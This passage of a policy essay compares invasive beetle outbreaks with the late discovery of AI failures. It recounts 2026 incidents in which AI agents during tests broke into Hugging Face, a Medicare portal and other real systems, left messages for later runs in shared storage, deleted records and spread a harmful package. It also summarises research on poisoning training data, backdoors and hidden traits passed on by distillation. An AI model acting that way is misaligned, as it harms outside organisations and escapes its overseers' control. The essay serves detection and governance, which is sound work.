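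Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its automated monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise, flagged it early in the following week. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly identified the attacker as an autonomous system of agents. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used or who was running them, and it reported the attack to the police.

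OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in the company's research systems. According to the technical report OpenAI published that August, this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, however, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They called Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day, ten days after the break-in began. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

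The ten days look short partly because the count starts on 11 July. OpenAI had been receiving warning signs for weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Agents continued to do both | 46 |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
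| 5 July | A serious compromise of an internal service, found after it had failed | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July | 6 |

In early July, the incident managers did not yet understand that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. As in Michigan, several people had each noticed something odd, but nobody put the observations together.

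OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the dates of the early signs in May and June rest on OpenAI's own account.

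Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. But the agents had already downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, and neither company could undo the copying.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

OpenAI took much longer to find an earlier break-in. On the morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, one of its agents was researching medical spending for an internal test when it gained access to non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The first public accounts used the US date, 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on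 23 November.

OpenAI found the incident while searching what it called billions of test and training runs, a search it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the incident, or 84 counting from the American date. OpenAI attributed the wait since August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, objected to the delay and to OpenAI's decision to report the breach by emailing a mailbox for security tips from the public.

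That email arrived at 2.42 am, and staff first saw it about 35 hours later, during a daily check of the mailbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, and Albanese told the public on 24 September, 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, and the government took 14 to announce it. More than two-fifths of the time passed after OpenAI had found the incident. By comparison, Michigan announced the emerald ash borer and imposed a quarantine a week after a specialist confirmed the species.

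OpenAI was also slower than a timetable it later gave for its public reports. On 18 September, the day after its disclosure of six other incidents reached the Australian press, a ministerial aide noted the company's promise to publish cases needing a minor investigation within 12 business days. Twelve business days from 12 August would have been 28 August.

The consequences were small this time. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. But the portal stayed vulnerable for 88 days after the break-in, and anyone else who found the weakness in that time could have used it. Earlier notice would have let the agency fix it sooner.

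The government's first public account was also incomplete. Albanese said the agent might have contacted three other government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling those contacts "entirely normal". The later documents show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those websites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, before it turned to the Medicare portal.

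### What searches of old logs found

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led a rival, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own logs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff started on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model taking part in a hacking test had reached the real systems of an outside organisation, although Anthropic believed the tests had no internet connection. The company notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

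The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed them. If a reviewer reads a random share *f* of the runs, the chance of reading at least one of the six is

1 − (1 − *f*)^6.

Reading 1% of the runs gives about a 6% chance of finding the problem. Raising that to 95% means reading about 39% of them, or some 55,000 runs, which is practical only with automated help. Anthropic's search, which used AI agents, took about a day. The incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three or four months mainly because nobody had looked, and Anthropic accepts that closer review of the logs or monitoring during the tests could have found the problem sooner.

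In August, while gathering logs to share with METR, staff found a set that the search agents had overlooked. It contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million logs. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million logs (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

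The second search covered far more than the first, which had found three of the four known incidents. The second search would still miss a failure that left no sign of internet access, such as the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Anthropic also relied on its own model to review the flagged logs. It has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to logs from outside the period of the incidents.

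Anthropic did not fully understand the incidents when it found them. In July, it described the three cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had been told they were in a simulation. After studying the logs further, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. Its first report on one break-in described copied credentials and access to a database, and the later assessment adds that the model deleted records.

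An outside organisation can also notice the damage without recognising the cause. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository. The repository's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic learned that its model was responsible only when it searched its logs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the same model took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute, rather than the company that built the model, reported the failure on 4 August.

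There is much less evidence about Google. The Ukrainian local news site bzh.life reported in September, in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, that Google's Gemini model had gained access to three companies' systems during a security test in May. The article does not give the date of discovery or name who found the problem. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January.

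### Who noticed, and how quickly

The detection delay in this table is the time from the start of each failure until somebody noticed that something was wrong, whether or not they knew which AI system was responsible.

| Failure | Onset | First recognised | Detection delay | Made public | What could not be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April, by users and OpenAI | About 3 days | By 29 April | Advice already acted on |
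| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 13–15 July, by the victim | 2–4 days | 16 July | Copying of private code and data |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August, in OpenAI's log search | Up to 54 days | 24 September | Reading of non-public files |
| Anthropic, first three | April 2026 or later | 24 July, in Anthropic's log search | Up to 12–16 weeks | 30 July | Copying of credentials; perhaps the deletion of records |
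| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | August, by staff gathering logs | 6–8 months | September | Not stated |
| Google's Gemini | May 2026 | Not known | Less than 5 months | By September | Not known |

Outsiders noticed failures within days, while companies searching their logs took weeks or months. But outsiders noticed only the conspicuous ones, so their speed does not show that they are better at finding failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left more than 17,000 recorded events over a weekend. Of the four organisations whose awareness is known, only Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The other three, where the break-ins were smaller, learned of them from the company whose model had broken in.

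The public also had little chance to notice most of these failures. Of the models involved, only GPT-4o was misbehaving in a product people used. The others were in tests, mostly without the safeguards companies add to public versions. Anyone might come across a longhorned beetle, but only the company and anyone the model affects can observe it in an internal test.

Hugging Face's discovery led to others. It helped OpenAI recognise its own agents' part in the attack. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic's search, and OpenAI found the Medicare incident in its wider review. Without Hugging Face's monitoring, the Medicare and Anthropic incidents might have stayed unnoticed in the logs for much longer. The Brooklyn beetle outbreak had similarly helped Chicago recognise its own.

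The true delays are probably longer than the table implies, because it includes only failures that someone has found. A failure that began in January 2026 and takes two years to discover can't appear in it before 2028. This bias is stronger for AI than for the beetles, because several of the beetle outbreaks began in the 1990s and people have had more time to find them.

### What the delay cost

None of these events reproduced as a pest does. Each of Anthropic's test runs ended after 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. Nothing was left to spread unnoticed, so an extra month of delay in discovery did not multiply the harm as it would have with either beetle.

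The harm from the GPT-4o update grew roughly in proportion to the time it was in use. OpenAI restored the old version about five days after the rollout began. If the update had stayed in place for 54 days, people would have had about eleven times as many conversations with it. A beetle outbreak grows much faster. At Carteret's growth rate, doubling the seven-year delay would in theory have increased the number of infested trees about 600-fold.

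Late discovery of the break-ins mostly delayed repairs. The Medicare portal stayed open to other intruders, and the organisations in Anthropic's tests had no reason to change their stolen credentials until the company contacted them on 27 July.

The closest thing to growth happened inside OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. From May, agents in separate runs found messages that earlier agents had left in shared storage and added their own, so information persisted after the run that produced it. More agents joined as more runs found the messages, but OpenAI had started all of those runs. Early on 20 July, OpenAI staff disabled the 311 storage areas the agents had been using for messages.

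## Which AI harms could spread like a hidden pest

None of the AI failures that companies found in 2025 and 2026 reproduced the way beetles do, so late discovery did not multiply the damage as it did in the beetle outbreaks. Other AI harms could spread more like a pest. The outbreaks suggest four questions to ask about each one: what copies it, whether it is visible, whether anyone can find its carriers and whether anyone can remove it from them.

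Several writers have compared AI with living things that spread. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on the break-in at Hugging Face, likens AI agents that run without an owner to a new species entering an ecosystem. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) examines when AI systems could start to evolve as organisms do. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems get copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment decides. TechRadar's article on that paper, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, mentions invasive species only in its headline and compares AI with bacteria and insects that become resistant to antibiotics and pesticides. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Dolnick Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

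The parallels below with the emerald ash borer and the Asian longhorned beetle are inferences from the history of the outbreaks and do not come from these works.

| Harm | What makes copies | Does it show? | Can anyone find the carriers? | Can anyone clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash borer, for comparison | The insect, and people moving wood | Not for several years | Mostly by peeling bark | Only tree by tree |
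| Trait hidden in training data | Developers who train one model on another's output | Not in the data | Partly, in small tests | In small tests |
| Poisoned training documents | Developers who collect text from the web | Only when a trigger appears | Only if a filter recognises them | Clean training weakens some |
| Released model weights | Anyone who downloads them | The release does, private copies do not | Public copies only | No |
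| Hosted model | Its maker | Often, if the public uses it | Yes | Yes, in about a day |

### Traits hidden in training data

Developers often train a new model on text that another model wrote, a practice called distillation. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that this can pass on more than the text appears to contain. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists, which means they trained it further on this small dataset. The student's training data didn't include the instruction about owls, but the student came to prefer them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found that misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its makers' intentions) could pass to a student in the same way.

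The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, the models that developers start from before fine-tuning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4.1 as teacher and a Qwen model as student. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. If student and teacher start from the same weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), a small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. This is not guaranteed if they start from different weights.

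The limit to one base model resembles the ash borer's limit to ash and its close relatives, but more recent experiments suggest that the limit on models is not absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), animal preferences passed between small models that differed in starting weights, training data or design. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control student. When one was a Pythia model and the other came from the OLMo family, 14% did. Among those students, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points within the same model and 2.5 points across the two families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. The two results are compatible if the effect across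 families is real but usually too weak to notice.

Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is within one family. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a number called the rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the transfer peaked at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison but tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) separately for each rank, and found that the smallest add-ons transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time,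 compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

Feng and colleagues' correction looks sound, because a learning rate that suits one rank can be wrong for another. They also found that the transfer was stronger with more distinct training examples, and that training all the weights took far more data than training a small add-on. Full training is therefore a weaker safeguard than Nief and colleagues' result implied.

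Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depended on context. They trained students on number lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, then tested them with the same standing instructions as in training. Students mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers with the Qwen model's default instructions, and in up to 97.9% with instructions that called the model ChatGPT. Without any instructions, students from either group did so in at most about 13% of answers, not far above the 8.9% for a model with no such training. A trait that mostly disappears without the training instructions does less harm, but a tester who uses different instructions could also miss it, much as inspectors who searched only the lowest few metres of ash trunks could miss an infestation higher up.

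Dubiński and colleagues tested whether traits more complicated than a favourite animal would transfer. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number lists from that teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. They also steered a teacher into cheating at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Some of these results required the student to learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next word or number rather than from the finished text, so traits would probably spread less to a model trained only on another model's published answers.

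The students were always weaker than their teachers. In a letter-counting test, training raised the teacher's accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. The student reached 59.8%, so it acquired about 48% of the teacher's gain. If each later student in a chain kept the same share of its teacher's gain, the third would gain only about 7 points. Around Carteret, by contrast, the number of beetle-infested trees grew about 2.5-fold each year. A hidden trait could still reach many models, because one popular teacher can have thousands of students, but it would be weak in each of them unless later training strengthened it.

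Nobody can find such a trait by reading the training data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose comparing weights instead. They have a suspect teacher write several datasets on different tasks, and train a fresh copy of the base model on each. Every copy should move by a similar amount in the direction of the trait, whereas movement towards useful skills should vary from task to task. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

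*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹*Δ̄*,

where *Δ̄* is the average change in the weights and *S* measures how much the changes differ between datasets. If the two directions vary independently, this amounts to dividing each direction's average by its variance. Suppose that in four datasets a skill moves the weights by 14, 14, 2 and 2 units, and the trait moves them by 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9. The skill's average is 8 and its variance 36, which gives 0.22. The trait's average is 1 and its variance 0.01, which gives 100. A signal that was eight times smaller than the skill is now 450 times larger.

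The method recovered animal preferences in a small Qwen model and suppressed them with little loss of ability. Unlike earlier defences, it does not require a developer to know what trait to look for. But it is laborious, more like girdling an ash than hanging a pheromone trap. It takes several training runs for each suspect teacher. It always returns some direction, even when no trait exists, and a person then has to exaggerate that direction in a model and judge whether the resulting behaviour is harmful. It could also miss a trait that appears in only some datasets.

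### Poisoned training documents

An attacker can plant documents on the public web that teach a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many such documents it takes. Models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, were trained on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. With 250 of these documents, all four sizes produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to work.

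The attack worked as well on the 13-billion-parameter model as on the smallest one, even though the larger model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its data. People had expected the extra clean text to make large models harder to poison.

A poisoned document can spread when developers collect it, much as larvae spread when people ship the crate they are in. Several developers may collect the same web page, so one attacker could poison several companies' models, and each model would behave normally in ordinary tests. The documents do not multiply, however, and an attack needs roughly a minimum number of them to work. If a filter removed 150 of the 250 documents, the remaining 100 would probably not be enough. This is a little like the Allee threshold, the density below which an insect population tends to die out. Unlike a sparse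 beetle population, though, an attacker can get back above the threshold by planting more documents.

Finding one poisoned document is much easier than finding most of them. A random sample of 1.2% of the training documents has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned ones, by the same formula as for Anthropic's logs. For the largest model, that sample is about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too many for people to check but feasible for software. The software would still have to recognise the document as poisoned, which is easier for a page of gibberish than for an article with a subtle false instruction.

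Souly and colleagues tried only a few simple behaviours and did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a public assistant. Continued training on clean text weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. However, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors survived later clean training in models of up to 4 billion parameters that operate a computer through typed commands. These models are still small, and experiments of this kind cannot show whether anyone has poisoned a commercial model.

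Defenders also have to remove backdoors whose triggers they do not know. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests whether unlearning a known backdoor could help remove an unknown one, by planting eight backdoors in models and then training against them.

### Released weights and hosted models

Some companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download, run and alter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's models. When the GPT-4o update turned out to be sycophantic, the company went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that nobody can recall weights after release.

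Of the harms in the table, released weights come closest to an established pest. People copy them, as people carried ash borers in firewood, though the weights do not copy themselves. People also alter them, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of open text models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

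A company's release of a model is easy to notice, whereas the emerald ash borer went undetected around Detroit for a decade. The spread of the model's copies is harder to see. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that the developer has no central point from which to monitor how people use downloaded weights. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency has a similar problem with private firewood. Developers can watermark a model's output or fingerprint the model itself so that others can trace altered copies, but these marks are harder to keep working when users can modify the model. Developers can also check public websites for altered versions, and look at misuse of similar hosted models for clues to how people use the downloaded ones.

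A company that hosts its own AI model runs every copy, so it can find and replace them all. Foresters cannot do this with a beetle. OpenAI needed only about a day to replace a faulty GPT-4o update with the earlier version. But central control also spreads faults quickly. That update took a day to reach users of a service that about 500 million people used each week, which is faster than any insect could spread. A patch also comes only after somebody notices the fault, and it cannot retrieve data that a model has already copied. Correcting a teacher model would not remove a trait from student models that other developers had already trained on its output.

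AI agents are also limited by where they can run. *On the Loose* notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face never copied their own weights off OpenAI's computers, so staff could always have switched them off. The essay predicts that some agents will eventually move between providers and pay for their own computing, and that no regulation can prevent this. But it also gives one reason why such agents might not multiply without limit, which is that every copy needs expensive computing power, just as every ash borer larva needs living ash.

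Agents can also pass on instructions without copying any weights. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports experiments in which an idea planted in one AI agent spread through a small group and diverted the others from their tasks. The first agent did much of the spreading, and the idea spread less when it had to pass through a longer chain of agents, which resembles the losses in the letter-counting test. In both cases, a developer who finds the source early may stop most of the spread.

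### Reporting duties

Plant health laws make people report a pest, and then make officials survey outward from the find and restrict the movement of carriers. AI laws so far cover mainly the first step:

| Rules | Apply from | Deadline for a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services |
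| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually 15 days, less for deaths or damage to critical infrastructure | National authorities |

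California's law applies to developers of the most advanced models. The "critical safety incidents" it covers include harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the two deadlines. Developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. These assessments matter because many of the 2026 failures happened in internal tests that outsiders could not see.

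All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they never start if the developer never searches its logs. OpenAI had documented its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August 2026 and told the agency on 10 September. If rules like these had applied, California's deadline would have fallen on 27 August and New York's on 15 August. They would have cut the delay by two to four weeks, but would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the break-in.

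They probably would not have applied to the break-in either, because it hurt nobody and so fell far below a threshold of death, injury or catastrophe. Plant health officials set their threshold much lower. In Chicago, one live beetle brought inspectors to the street, long before the insect had killed many trees. Requiring a report only after an injury is more like requiring one only after the trees have died.

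California also exempts the reports from its public records law, according to the CalMatters digest of the bill, so another company might not recognise the same failure in its own logs. This matters because public news of one case led people to others, both with the longhorned beetle and with AI agents. The exemption does have a purpose, since a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit. Another gap is that the duty to report falls on the developer, and not on everyone who downloads and alters an open model.

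California lets members of the public file reports, according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack. Public reports were the most productive way of finding the longhorned beetle. For AI, they will help most with products that people use, and hardly at all with a hidden trait or an unused backdoor.

The more useful lesson from the tree surveys may be delimitation, which means searching around a find to learn how far the pest has spread. None of the deadlines in the table by itself requires a company that finds one break-in to search the rest of its logs, and Anthropic's wider search was voluntary. These reporting rules also don't stop the carriers from moving, as a quarantine does. A comparable AI rule might forbid other developers to train on a suspect model's output until somebody has tested the model for hidden traits.

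### Correcting later or controlling early

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the best-known case for waiting in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He thinks regulators who act on imagined worst cases often prevent the wrong thing, and also prevent benefits that go unnoticed because the products never existed. People adapt to new technology, and courts and regulators can deal with injuries as they appear, when they have better information.

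The longhorned beetle supports his argument because officials in Chicago and New Jersey eradicated it even though they began three to seven years after it arrived. They needed to respond well, but they didn't need to predict the outbreak. The ash borer also supports his argument, because a rule against it would have been hard to write in advance. It belongs to a genus of more than 3,200 species and mostly attacks weakened trees in its native Asia, so a regulator in 1990 had little reason to single it out.

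*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a general regime for all AI is unlikely to work for now, because capabilities spread quickly to small developers whom governments can hardly observe. It proposes governing only the most advanced models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the most capable ones by 6 to 12 months. A strict release rule in one country could therefore come too late, like Ontario's ash-free belt, which crews finished after the beetle had probably already crossed.

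David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the opposite danger in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could easily change it but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the motor car. An early British royal commission thought its worst problem was the dust from untarred roads.

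The ash borer fits this dilemma closely. In the early 1990s, dealing with a few infested trees or a single shipment might have been enough, but nobody knew the beetle was there. By the time officials knew about it in 2003, it occupied 6,500 km². General precautions are a partial solution because they do not depend on foresight. Heat treatment, for example, kills insects in packaging wood whatever their species, so officials could have required it without knowing which beetle to fear. However, it did not stop all longhorned beetles after countries adopted it.

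Collingridge recommended keeping technologies flexible so that mistakes are easy to correct, rather than banning whatever society cannot predict. For AI, this is a reason to offer a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers according to tested safety, and holding back any model that its developer cannot release safely. But outside researchers learn a great deal from open models, and *On the Loose* argues that people may need more of them to defend themselves against hostile agents.

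Thierer and Collingridge disagree mainly about how much a late correction can repair. Suppose an early precaution costs *c*, including lost benefits, a serious harm has probability *p*, and *D* is the damage that remains even after a good later response. The precaution is worth taking if

*c* < *pD*.

With a hosted chatbot, *D* is usually small because the maker can withdraw the model, so Thierer's approach makes sense. With published weights, *D* includes everything anyone later does with the copies, so a much smaller probability justifies a precaution. Hidden traits fall in between, since a developer can retrain a student model but first has to know that something is wrong with it. In all three cases, *p* is the hardest to estimate. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) treats this deep uncertainty as a central difficulty in deciding when to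 intervene, and names training on AI-written data as one of the feedback loops that cause it.

Early control need not be total. *Evolvable AI* recommends "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, out of concern that anything less would favour systems that escape. The campaigns against the Asian longhorned beetle succeeded with much less control than that. In Chicago, ground crews missed about half the infested trees in their first survey, but the beetle spread slowly and the crews could return. These campaigns would be a poor guide to AI systems that learn to avoid inspection, though such systems remain hypothetical. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* notes that researchers have kept their experiments with evolving programs inside sandboxes, closed environments that the programs cannot leave.

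### How much two beetles can prove

Two insects are a small and biased sample, chosen because people found both late and the outcomes differed. About 78% of the completed eradication programmes that Tobin and colleagues studied succeeded, so the ash borer is the exception, though the rate may be high partly because agencies tend not to attempt hopeless cases. Most insects that arrive in a new country never establish themselves, and many flawed AI models may similarly fall out of use before they do much damage. These two cases therefore cannot show how often an unnoticed AI failure will become a disaster.

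The two beetle cases are better evidence about how a disaster can happen. Small outbreaks can grow for years while each infested tree looks healthy, and a programme with an effective way to kill the pest can still fail because it cannot find it. In Tobin and colleagues' larger set, programmes against pests that were easy to detect succeeded more often, which gives the second point some support. Whether the point applies to AI depends on facts about AI, such as whether hidden traits persist through several generations of models.

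Analogies also influence people in ways that have little to do with how well they fit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing AI with nuclear technology, found that authors often use the comparison for purposes that don't depend on similarity, such as making ambitious proposals seem fit for discussion. A story about dead ash trees could likewise make strict AI rules seem fit for discussion, and the eradication of the Asian longhorned beetle in Chicago could have the same effect on proposals to wait.

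The beetles also did not plan how to evade inspectors, whereas someone who poisons training data can study the filters first and write documents to pass them. The record of accidental invasions therefore probably makes deliberate harms of this kind look easier to detect than they will be.
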